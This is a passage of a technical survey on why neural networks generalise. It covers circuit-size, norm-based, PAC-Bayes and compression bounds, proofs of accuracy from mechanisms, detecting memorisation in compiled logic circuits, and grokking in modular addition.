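The rule in the ten-input example uses three gates. There are about 130 million ways to wire three gates, so specifying one takes 27 bits. With 80 randomly drawn examples and δ = 5%, the bound on the error rate is (18.7 + 3.0)/80 = 0.27. Anyone who finds a three-gate circuit that fits the data can therefore expect at least 73% accuracy on new inputs. The actual accuracy was 100%. A lookup table with 30 entries of ten bits each takes 300 bits, which gives a bound of 2.6. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

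We can estimate how much this repair would add to Snyder and Vishwanath's capacities. The shape of their formula depends on the list of boundary states, and describing each state takes one bit per neuron. The nine-layer network has very roughly 100 hidden neurons, so six states take about 600 bits and 144 states about 14,400. Adding these to the capacities of 335 and 22,000 would at most triple the first and less than double the second. Ignoring constants, both totals would stay far below 710,000. The main idea therefore still holds, although the paper doesn't carry out this step. A bound on real data would also need a complete list of boundary states, which the paper's grid search can't guarantee.

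This argument gives a valid bound for any description language fixed in advance, not just logic. The bound is useful when the functions that training finds have short descriptions in that language.

### Bounds from the size of the weights

Norm-based bounds solve the problem of the after-the-fact class in a similar way. One can sort all networks by norm beforehand and pay a small charge for the level where training ends up. For layer l, let

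- Fₗ be the square root of the sum of its squared weights (the Frobenius norm),
- Sₗ be the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector (the spectral norm),
- Mₗ be the sum of the lengths of its neurons' incoming weight vectors.

Let γ be the margin before dividing by any norm. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), bounds the square of the gap by a multiple of

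(F₁² × F₂² × … × F_L²) / (mγ²),

and *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), by a multiple of

(S₁² × S₂² × … × S_L²) × (M₁²/S₁² + … + M_L²/S_L²) / (mγ²).

These are the simplified forms that Snyder and Vishwanath give. The originals have more factors, including one in the 2015 bound that grows exponentially with depth.

Both formulas multiply the norms of the layers, and this can be badly wrong when the layers undo one another. Suppose a twenty-layer network takes two positive inputs. Each odd layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and each even layer does the reverse. Every neuron is always on, each pair of layers cancels out, and the network returns its input unchanged. Yet each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 2²⁰, or about a million. Even if all twenty layers just copy both numbers, each has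 a Frobenius norm of √2, and the product is 1,024.

Norms also don't depend on the signs of the weights. R(x) − R(−x) equals x, while R(x) + R(−x) equals |x|, yet the two networks have identical layer norms. If the label is "true" when the result is at least 1, the first network's label changes once along the line, at x = 1, and the second's changes twice, at x = −1 and x = 1. Snyder and Vishwanath explain that their measure does better on simple data because whether a network is linear overall depends on how its layers fit together, which can't be determined by scoring the layers separately.

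In Snyder and Vishwanath's plots, the Boolean measure is orders of magnitude below the norm-based ones for all nine networks. I would discount this somewhat, because the plots compare a valid bound with one that isn't valid yet. The legend also gives the norm-based quantities in squared form and the Boolean one with a square root. If the curves follow the legend, this inflates the norm-based values wherever they exceed 1. The norm-based measures also spike after about 1,000 training steps, but the Boolean one doesn't. Snyder and Vishwanath suggest that the weights may be realigning at that point without changing how the neuron boundaries intersect.

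A bound can be far too large and still be informative, if it is larger for networks that generalise worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional image networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings, and checked how well over 40 measures ranked them by generalisation gap. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some ranked the networks backwards. The best measures were based on sharpness, meaning how quickly the training error rises when one perturbs the weights. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), argued that averaging over so many experiments hides failures, and that no measure was reliable when judged by the settings where it did worst.

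Nagarajan and Kolter raised a deeper objection in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They first showed that several norm-based bounds grow with the size of the training set, even though the test error falls. They then constructed cases in which no uniform convergence bound can work. In one, a network learns to tell apart two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space and makes few errors on new points. But when each training point is moved to the other sphere, the network misclassifies nearly all of them. The moved points look like an ordinary sample and could equally well have been the training set. So for almost any sample, training could have produced a network that is accurate in general but wrong on nearly that whole sample. A uniform convergence bound must cover every network training might produce, including this one, so it is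 vacuous.

This applies to VC bounds too, including the Boolean one. An exact formula has to reproduce every small flaw in the decision boundary, even flaws that random test points almost never hit. The more successful bounds use approximate descriptions, which can leave these flaws out.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds start from a prior, a probability distribution over classifiers that doesn't depend on the sample. After training, we can choose any other distribution, such as the trained weights plus some random noise. The divergence between the two distributions is the penalty, and it replaces B ln 2 in the formula above. If the network works just as well when its weights are slightly off, we don't need to specify them precisely, and the penalty drops. This is also a reason to expect sharpness to predict the gap. Dziugaite and Roy used the method in 2017 to obtain non-vacuous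 bounds for noisy networks with many more weights than training examples.

Compression bounds rely on finding a short code for one network. Usually the code describes a simplified version of the network, and the guarantee covers only that version, whereas Snyder and Vishwanath's measure applies to the original network.

Both methods now work for language models, where older ones mostly fail. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that VC bounds, and many PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights themselves, are often vacuous for models this large. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) obtain non-vacuous bounds for complete language models with low-precision weights by basing the complexity penalty on a model's behaviour instead of its stored form. If several settings of the weights give the same loss on every input, they add up the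 prior probabilities of those settings and calculate the penalty from the total.

Eamaz and Soltanalian tested all 512 three-by-three weight matrices with entries of ±1, at two levels of numerical precision, on all 125 possible inputs. Identifying one of the 1,024 combinations of matrix and precision takes 10 bits, but identifying its behaviour took only 8.4, which corresponds to three combinations sharing the same behaviour. When they also allowed zeros in the matrices, identifying a combination took 15.3 bits and identifying its behaviour took 11.9, which corresponds to ten combinations sharing it. The resulting guarantee holds for all behaviours at once, so it remains valid when someone uses the same data to choose the model.

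For billion-parameter models, the tightest bounds come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. Earlier bounds relied on rounding the trained weights to about 4 bits each, so the code grew with the model regardless of what it had learned. Qiu and colleagues encode the training instead:

1. A student model generates candidate training samples from its own current distribution, using a random seed that the decoder also has.
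2. A teacher model, which usually trains on real data, picks one of the candidates in such a way that the choice follows the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate, and the student trains on it.

Recording each choice takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student. Where the two agree, it takes almost no bits, even if the text is unpredictable. Anyone with the seed, the starting weights and the list of choices can repeat the process and get exactly the same student.

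For models whose size is well matched to their training budget, this code takes about 1 bit per parameter. The bound is tighter than the one from 4-bit rounding, even if we assume rounding does no damage, and it tightens further as models and data grow together. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones have shorter codes. I find this the most persuasive evidence that big networks learn functions much simpler than their parameter counts suggest, although the code describes the student, not the original model.

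However, a short code does not guarantee a small circuit. To use this code, the decoder has to repeat the whole training process, and the resulting model still performs billions of operations on each input. A low bound of this kind supports the claim that the function has a short description in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, but it leaves open whether a small circuit can compute the function.

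The choice of prior also affects what a bound explains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies a later stage of training, in which a language model is trained on problems with checkable answers. Its bound takes the pretrained model as given and penalises only the update. This is legitimate because the prior doesn't depend on those problems. But the bound explains only why this last stage generalises, and not what the model learned before it.

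### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

Knowing the circuit a network has learned may give us another way to guarantee accuracy, by letting us prove that the network's answers are right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

The network's attention step gives each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so the largest number dominates. A second step copies that number to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

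There are only 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, so running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues used the mechanism to find shorter proofs. They showed that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the related sequences with four, which removes most of the cases. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever remains.

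| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking numbers three at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five points lower. The low figures further down reflect gaps in the explanation, since the networks are the same in every row. When the simple approximation of attention was closer to the real computation, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for the same length of proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found the same pattern in networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, where a more complete account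 of the mechanism gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier, partial accounts. Proof length and the tightness of the bound can therefore be used to test how good an explanation is.

These proofs need no statistics because the correct answer and the full range of inputs are known. Relying on this knowledge is also their main limitation as an account of generalisation, because nobody can write down the correct label for every possible photograph. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend the method to language models. It aims to prove that loss is low on the training dataset, and showing that loss is also low on new data would still require a separate argument.

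Scaling up is also hard because errors can compound across layers. Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sketches how to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers with one shared set of features. The error after each layer is at most the error before it multiplied by the most that the layer can stretch a difference, plus a new error for that layer. With a stretch factor of 2, an error in the first of eleven layers could be about a thousand times larger by the end. The bounds are informative within some single layers but vacuous for the full model.

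Norm-based bounds have the same problem. In both cases, the calculation multiplies worst cases layer by layer, while most of the errors in the real network cancel or fade. Gross and colleagues ran into this even with one-layer transformers. When they approximated each of several matrices separately, the small errors could compound enough in the worst case to make the bound trivial, although the actual error of the product was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up. If so, a network could follow a simple rule almost perfectly and still have no short proof of its accuracy.

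Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to adapt renormalisation, a family of methods from physics for working out which fine details can safely be ignored at a larger scale. So far this is only a research agenda. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has working algorithms for a more modest goal, proving that a learned circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. Such a proof makes the circuit a trustworthy description of the network in that region, even where the network is wrong.

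## Can memorisation be detected in a network's logic gates?

Memorisation leaves traces in a network's gates, but anyone who wants to can hide them. Chatterjee and Mishchenko use counterfactual simulation to look for signals that respond to only a few training examples. The method needs the model and its training data but no test data.

### Removing the rare signals

The first step is to compile the model into inverters and two-input AND and XOR gates. A program then runs the whole training set through the circuit and counts how often each signal is 0 and how often it is 1. A value is rare if the signal takes it on at most l examples. The program runs every example through again, flipping any rare value that comes up before passing it on. The more training answers this makes wrong, the more the model relied on signals that pick out individual examples.

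The lookup table from the ten-input example has 30 entries, and each entry's signal is 1 for exactly one of the 80 training examples. With l = 1, all 30 of these 1s are rare values. Flipping them turns every entry off, so the table outputs 0 for every example and gets only the 50 with label 0 right. Training accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, which is also the table's accuracy on unseen inputs. The three-gate rule loses no accuracy, because each of its signals is 0 for many examples and 1 for many others.

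A lookup table for MNIST would compare an incoming image with each of the 60,000 training images and answer "zero" if none matched. With l = 1, no image matches any more, so the table always answers "zero" and is right about 10% of the time, which is chance.

Simply counting the rare values would be cruder, because some of them don't affect the answer. For example, a rare 1 has no effect on an AND gate whose other input is 0.

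### Three networks and two forests

Chatterjee and Mishchenko applied the method to their three compiled MNIST networks, which share one architecture and have 35 to 52 million gates each. Two trained on the correct labels, one for 2 epochs (passes through the data) and the other for 100. The third trained on shuffled labels for 300 epochs. The last column below gives the fall in training accuracy at l = 64, where a value counts as rare if it occurs on at most about 0.1% of the images.

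| Network | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Fall at l = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 2 epochs | 97% | 97% | 1.4 points |
| Correct labels, 100 epochs | 99.90% | 98.24% | 20 points |
| Shuffled labels, 300 epochs | 91.27% | 9.73% | about 45 points |

The method correctly ranks the three networks by generalisation gap, although nothing in the circuit shows that it came from a neural network. But the size of the fall is hard to interpret. The second network loses 20 points and has a gap of under 2, while the third loses 45 and has a gap of over 80. The second network also does better on new images than the first, despite its much larger fall. Long training seems to have taught it to treat a few awkward images separately without damaging what it had already learned about the others.

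Random errors are a less sensitive test. When the researchers flipped each signal in the circuit with the same small probability, the network trained for 100 epochs did not deteriorate faster than the one trained for 2.

Building the circuit with a different multiplier design or without XOR gates changed the results, although the networks still computed the same functions. When all three networks used the same design, the more overfitted ones still fell faster. Comparisons across designs can be misleading. At l = 256, the 2-epoch network with the alternative multipliers did worse than the 100-epoch network without XOR gates.

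For example, suppose a circuit should output its first input, a, and ignore b and c. A wire from a to the output does this, and so does an OR of four ANDs, one for each combination of b and c with a = 1. If the training set contains all eight inputs once, each AND outputs 1 for only one example. With l = 1, the OR circuit therefore always outputs 0, while the wire still outputs a.

Comparisons between kinds of model are even less reliable. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs using a series of tests. Chatterjee and Mishchenko trained one forest of ten trees on correct MNIST labels and another on shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the first scored 95.58% on validation images and the second did no better than chance. The second forest's accuracy fell faster than the first's, as it should, but more slowly than that of the 2-epoch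 neural network, which had hardly overfitted.

The forest trained on the correct labels also has fewer gates, about 700,000 compared with 3 million for the one trained on shuffled labels. Trees grow until they fit the data, so memorising makes their circuits larger, but it doesn't enlarge the neural networks' circuits.

### How does a network store random labels?

In a plain lookup table, every training example activates its own signal. In the network trained on shuffled labels, 54,094 of the 60,000 examples, or about 90%, produced no signal value unique to them. The network trained for 100 epochs on correct labels had slightly fewer such examples. Even at l = 64, the shuffled-label network still gave about 46% of the training images their assigned labels, far above the 10% expected from guessing. So it stored most of the labels through signals that many images share.

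Chatterjee and Mishchenko conclude that gradient descent finds common patterns even in random data. That is plausible, but the absence of unique signals is weak evidence for it. In the forest trained on shuffled labels, each tree had memorised its data so thoroughly that most of its end points contained a single example, yet the forest's circuit also had few rare signals. The experiment rules out a plain lookup table, but not other ways of storing individual answers. Any patterns the network found were accidents of the training set, since they were useless on new images.

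The results are clearer when only some of the labels are random. The researchers trained 38 networks for different lengths of time on MNIST with half the labels randomised. They plotted training accuracy against l for eight of them, and all eight curves crossed at an accuracy of about 50%. The networks trained for longer started with higher accuracy, but it fell faster as l increased. With a third of the labels randomised, the curves crossed near two thirds, both on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images.

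The likely reason is that the networks learn the correctly labelled images early, using widely shared signals, and fit the wrong labels later with rarer ones, so removing rare signals destroys the fit to the wrong labels first. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) similarly proposed that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. Learning and memorising may therefore lie on a continuum, depending on how many examples share the signals involved. Chatterjee later developed this idea into an account of how the examples' gradients reinforce one another.

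Recent theory treats rules and exceptions as separate parts of one solution. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies data in which some labels follow a rule and the rest are random, and measures error on each group separately. *Deep lifts* (2026) constructs a network with a dedicated memorising part. This part reads one input coordinate and outputs zero except in narrow intervals around mislabelled training examples, where it outputs the correction needed to fit the wrong label.

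Each of these corrections would depend on a rare signal. If they were removed, the network should no longer fit its mislabelled training examples, but almost all its other answers should stay the same. A fall in training accuracy under counterfactual simulation can therefore reveal memorising that does little harm on new inputs. However, the network in *Deep lifts* was constructed for a proof, and gradient descent may store exceptions less tidily. In language models, memorising may even help. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes models that generalise from data they first learned by rote.

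### Hiding a lookup table

Chatterjee and Mishchenko ask whether seeing a model's circuit helps a buyer detect memorisation. In their example, Arthur pays Merlin, whom he doesn't trust, to build a model from a public dataset. There are no other data, so Arthur can't hold out a secret test set. If he can only query the model on the training examples, a lookup table looks perfect.

Counterfactual simulation would catch a plain lookup table, but Merlin can instead build the table as a tree of multiplexers, small circuits that use one control signal to choose between two others. Each uses one bit of the input as its control signal. Merlin chooses bits that split the training examples about evenly and keep a mixture of labels on both sides for as long as possible. Sixteen levels give 65,536 end points, enough for one per MNIST image if the splits are even.

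No signal in this tree needs to be rare. Every branch produces an output for every image, although the multiplexers above it discard most of these outputs. A branch's signal is therefore 1 for many training images and 0 for many others, even if the tree's final output depends on it for only a few. In a tree that computes parity, for example, if the first control bit is x₁, one branch computes the parity of the remaining bits and the other computes its opposite. Each is 1 on exactly half of all inputs, as is every signal below them except the constants at the bottom.

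A network can therefore pass the test without generalising, or fail it without overfitting if its circuit is badly designed. Converting every circuit to a standard form would remove the dependence on design but take far too much computation. Chatterjee and Mishchenko suggest making Merlin responsible for finding the most convincing circuit, which deals with badly designed circuits but not with disguised tables. They expect that any bound based on the current method would be vacuous. In preliminary experiments on forests, a stricter version that tracks rarity along whole paths through the circuit detected overfitting better.

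Merlin can't fake one kind of certificate, a short enough circuit. The bound for descriptions fixed in advance holds however he found the model, provided the training examples are a random sample. But the circuit has to be very short. For a classifier that fits all 60,000 MNIST training images, the bound on its error drops below 90%, the error rate of guessing, only if its description takes less than about 78,000 bits. Specifying a gate and its two inputs takes nearly 30 bits, so the limit is around 3,000 gates. The circuits compiled from the networks are more than 10,000 times larger than that.

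### Generalising with lookup tables

A model made entirely of lookup tables can still generalise. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, built networks from small tables and trained them without gradient descent or any other search. Each table receives k binary signals, chosen at random from the previous layer. For each of the 2ᵏ possible patterns, it counts how often the correct label was 0 and how often it was 1, then outputs the more common one. If a pattern occurs with label 1 three times and label 0 once, the table outputs 1 for that pattern. Once a layer is finished, its outputs become the inputs for the next.

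The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in black-and-white MNIST images, using five layers of 1,024 tables and one output table. The second column below is 60,000 divided by the number of rows in a table.

| Inputs per table (k) | Training images per row | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | 66% | 66% | 51% |
| 8 | 234 | 89% | 87% | 60% |
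| 12 | 15 | 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 14 | 4 | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 66% | 98% |

The second column may explain why this works. A table with eight inputs has only 256 rows, so it has to give hundreds of images the same answer and can record only tendencies they share. With 16 inputs, there are more rows than images, and a table can store individual cases. Later layers then combine many of these weak tendencies. With k = 8, the average table was right on 61% of the training images in the first layer and 88% in the fifth.

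At k = 12, the same kind of network fits 82% of random labels and reaches 90% test accuracy when trained on real ones, much like the networks in the random-label experiment. It also needs larger tables to fit random labels than real ones, even though it only memorises. Chatterjee points out that a similar difference in neural networks therefore doesn't show that they do more than memorise real data, as some researchers had inferred.

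However, tables are much less accurate than neural networks. A small convolutional network got 98% on the same digits, and even copying the label of the most similar training image got 97%. On a two-class version of CIFAR10, the tables scored 63%, against 71% for a convolutional network and 56% for logistic regression, a linear method. Counting the possible networks of tables gives a bound on the generalisation gap, but the bound is already 34 points at k = 2 and doubles whenever k grows by 2, so it is vacuous (above 100 points) from k = 6. Some networks of two-input tables don't generalise at all, so keeping the tables small isn't enough to ensure generalisation.

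### Training the gates directly

Other researchers train circuits from the start. In a differentiable logic gate network, each gate has two inputs, usually chosen at random, and training selects one of the 16 possible functions of two bits. Gradient descent can't choose directly between discrete functions, so during training each gate outputs a weighted mixture of all 16. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight.

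Accuracy usually drops at this last step, and researchers call the drop the discretisation gap. It has nothing to do with unseen data. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give an example with weights of 0.4 on "copy the first input", 0.3 on "copy the second" and 0.3 on OR. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the mixture outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. This is closest to OR, but the usual rule keeps "copy the first input". They avoid the problem by training the four outputs directly and rounding each one, while *Mind the Gap* (2025) has the network commit to single gates during training. (The title of Kim (2024), *Towards Narrowing the Generalization Gap in Deep Boolean Networks*, refers to yet another gap, the one in performance between Boolean networks and ordinary ones.)

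These circuits can be small. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) trained the connections as well as the gates, and reached 98.45% on MNIST with a single layer of 8,000 gates. Earlier networks with fixed random connections needed almost 50 times as many for similar accuracy. The 8,000 excludes the circuitry that adds up the votes for each digit, which would take very roughly another 40,000 gates. Even with those included, the total is about a thousandth of what Chatterjee and Mishchenko got by compiling ordinary networks of similar accuracy. Recognising digits evidently doesn't require a huge circuit, but this doesn't show that the functions ordinary networks compute have small circuits.

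The 8,000 gates are still too many for a guarantee. If each of the 784 pixels enters as one bit, specifying the gates and their connections takes about 190,000 bits. The resulting bound on the error rate is about 2, but an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway.

Building a model out of logic gates does not by itself make it generalise. On harder images, gate networks need far more gates and show a generalisation gap. Rüttgers and colleagues report that shallow gate networks fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly after a few iterations, so they moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and added randomly cropped and mirrored images. A considerable gap remained. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, didn't help, and they call closing the gap an open problem.

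Fewer gates do not always go with better results. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), weight decay slightly improved the CIFAR10 models, and the models trained with it tended to have more gates. One possible reason is that training starts with a strong preference for gates that merely copy an input, and weight decay weakens that preference. A later clean-up removes the copying gates, so a network with fewer of them keeps more of its gates.

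The closest link between circuit size and generalisation comes from data generated by a known circuit. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) replaced gradient descent with a search for weights that satisfy a set of constraints. One constraint is a minimum margin for every neuron, which pushes each neuron to depend on at most three inputs and so act as a simple gate. They generated data from random circuits with five layers of 32 gates and trained networks of the same shape.

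Specifying such a circuit takes about 1,868 bits, after allowing for different wirings that compute the same function. Each training example has 32 output bits, but some are predictable from others, so it supplies only 10.6 or 14.2 bits of information, depending on the type of gate. Specifying the circuit should therefore take about 176 or 132 examples, respectively. In the experiments, test accuracy stayed well below 100% with 128 examples and approached it with 256. Ordinary ReLU networks trained on the same data showed no such jump.

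This result depends on a well-chosen class of circuits, which the researchers could pick because they knew the number of layers and the size of the gates. In *Machine-learnable Sets*, Elser and Lal (2026) tried a similar method on shrunken MNIST images, for which nobody knows the right circuit. The network compressed each image into 12 bits and then reconstructed it. It got 86.2% of the pixels right on training images and 85.2% on new ones, so the gap was small but the fit was poor.

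Gradient descent can also find an exact rule when a penalty favours sparse weights. In another experiment in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, networks had to predict one step of a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbours'. With the penalty, ordinary networks reached 100% test accuracy from 96 and 128 training examples. They first fitted all the training data with weights that were far from sparse. Training accuracy then stayed at 100% while the penalty slowly fell, until the networks rather abruptly found the rule. The same penalty did not help on the random circuits, and when the task was to predict two steps at once, gradient descent struggled even to fit the training data.

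## What changes inside a network when it stops memorising and generalises?

Some small networks fit their training data early, do badly on new inputs for a long time, and then become almost perfect on them. Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking. Because memorising and generalising happen at different times, researchers can examine the same network before and after the jump. On one task, addition with wrap-around, the change is the growth of a circuit regular enough that researchers have written it as a formula.

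### Filling in a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Numbers modulo 97 wrap round after 96, so 90 + 10 gives 3. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the training entries that contained it. With half the table as training data, accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

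The networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed, compared with most other changes to training, although the million-step run used none. On some tables, the networks did not generalise at all. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised the training data, even when it included 95% of the entries.

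### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay. It soon fitted the training pairs, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. The finished network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles:

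1. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/113. The network's first layer turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention step and the hidden neurons multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They rely on the rule cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and a similar rule for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes the cosine of the summed angle minus the angle of c. This is 1 if c is right and lower if it is wrong.
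4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the right answer is 1. At frequency 1 each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The rule gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°, the angle of 1. (It is also the cosine of the angle of 6, so the network needs the sine as well.) Frequencies 2 and 3 make each unit two or three times as large. The candidates then score as follows:

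| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer beats its neighbours by only 0.38. With all three, it beats every other candidate by 3.5.

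A single frequency does much worse modulo 113, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, which scores 1. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Adding a second frequency helps, since the same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35. But an answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), and it takes a third, frequency 52, to give it a score below zero. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used these three frequencies plus 41 and 42. Four other networks, trained from different random initial weights, each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies varied between networks.

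### Testing the circuit

Periodic outputs alone would be weak evidence for this algorithm. The right answer depends only on a + b, and one can write any function of a + b modulo 113 as a sum of waves, so a network that added in some other way would have periodic outputs too. It is more telling that the network used only five of the 56 available frequencies, and that its inner parts fit the description. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. (The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer.)

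The output layer reads ten directions in the hidden neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those ten directions, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Deleting all the other frequencies from the outputs instead cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's computation was slightly harming its answers.

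They then applied the same deletions to snapshots from training. The restricted loss is measured with only the final network's frequencies kept in the outputs. The excluded loss is measured on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it shows how well the network fits those pairs without the circuit. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised, and its fit to the training pairs improved with or without those frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, test loss hardly moved, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, which means that the training answers increasingly relied on the circuit. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the weight norm dropped sharply, the memorised answers faded, and test accuracy jumped. The circuit was therefore mostly in place before the jump, and the last change was the removal of the memorised answers that interfered with it.

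Computing these measures requires knowing the final frequencies, and they do not predict when the jump will come. The restricted loss may also make the circuit seem to form earlier than it does. Each wave's strength is an average over all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, so keeping a few waves can spread some memorised answers to test pairs. This effect was probably small, because the restricted loss stayed high throughout the memorising phase.

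### The cost of memorising

Why would training replace a table that already fits the data? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss, because they make the network more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore shifts weight towards whichever circuit gives the same logits at a lower norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit. (A low norm does not necessarily mean few gates.)

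Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a certain confidence takes a squared norm of 1,000 with the general method and 1 per example with memorising. Memorising then needs the smaller norm only when there are fewer than 1,000 examples. Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so the crossover stays at 1,000. For grokking to occur, the general circuit must also be slower to learn, or the network would generalise from the start. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one right everywhere and one right only on the training data. Test loss never fell when the general table needed the larger norm for the same confidence, and it fell without delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

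The account makes several predictions about real networks, which Varma and colleagues tested mainly on addition modulo 113.

To produce a given logit, a memorising circuit should need a larger weight norm as the dataset grows, while the general circuit should need the same norm at any dataset size. Researchers tested this by training networks on random labels to isolate memorising. To isolate the general circuit, they used large datasets and kept the networks whose outputs came almost entirely from the trigonometric method. The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the first group and stayed flat in the second. It also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some general circuits. The comparison assumes that memorising random labels takes as large a norm as memorising true ones, which isn't guaranteed. Chatterjee's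 networks of lookup tables needed larger tables for random labels than for real ones.

A network that has generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table and then on a small part of it. Below a threshold size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and the threshold was almost identical at different strengths of weight decay. This is their best evidence because the networks already had the general circuit and nothing in the remaining data contradicted it, so they can't have failed merely because the circuit was hard to find.

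Near the threshold, both circuits might contribute to the output and produce middling test accuracy. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, or 12–16% of the table, at least six clearly ended that way. One stopped at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and might have looked like partial successes if training had ended sooner.

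The main gap in Varma and colleagues' theory is that it relies on weight decay, which grokking doesn't always need. The networks in Nanda and colleagues' experiments grokked only with weight decay or some other regulariser, but Power and colleagues' network grokked without one in a million-step run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits too, though less strongly than weight decay does. Their theory also assumes that the general circuit is slower to learn, and doesn't explain why.

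### Where the frequencies come from

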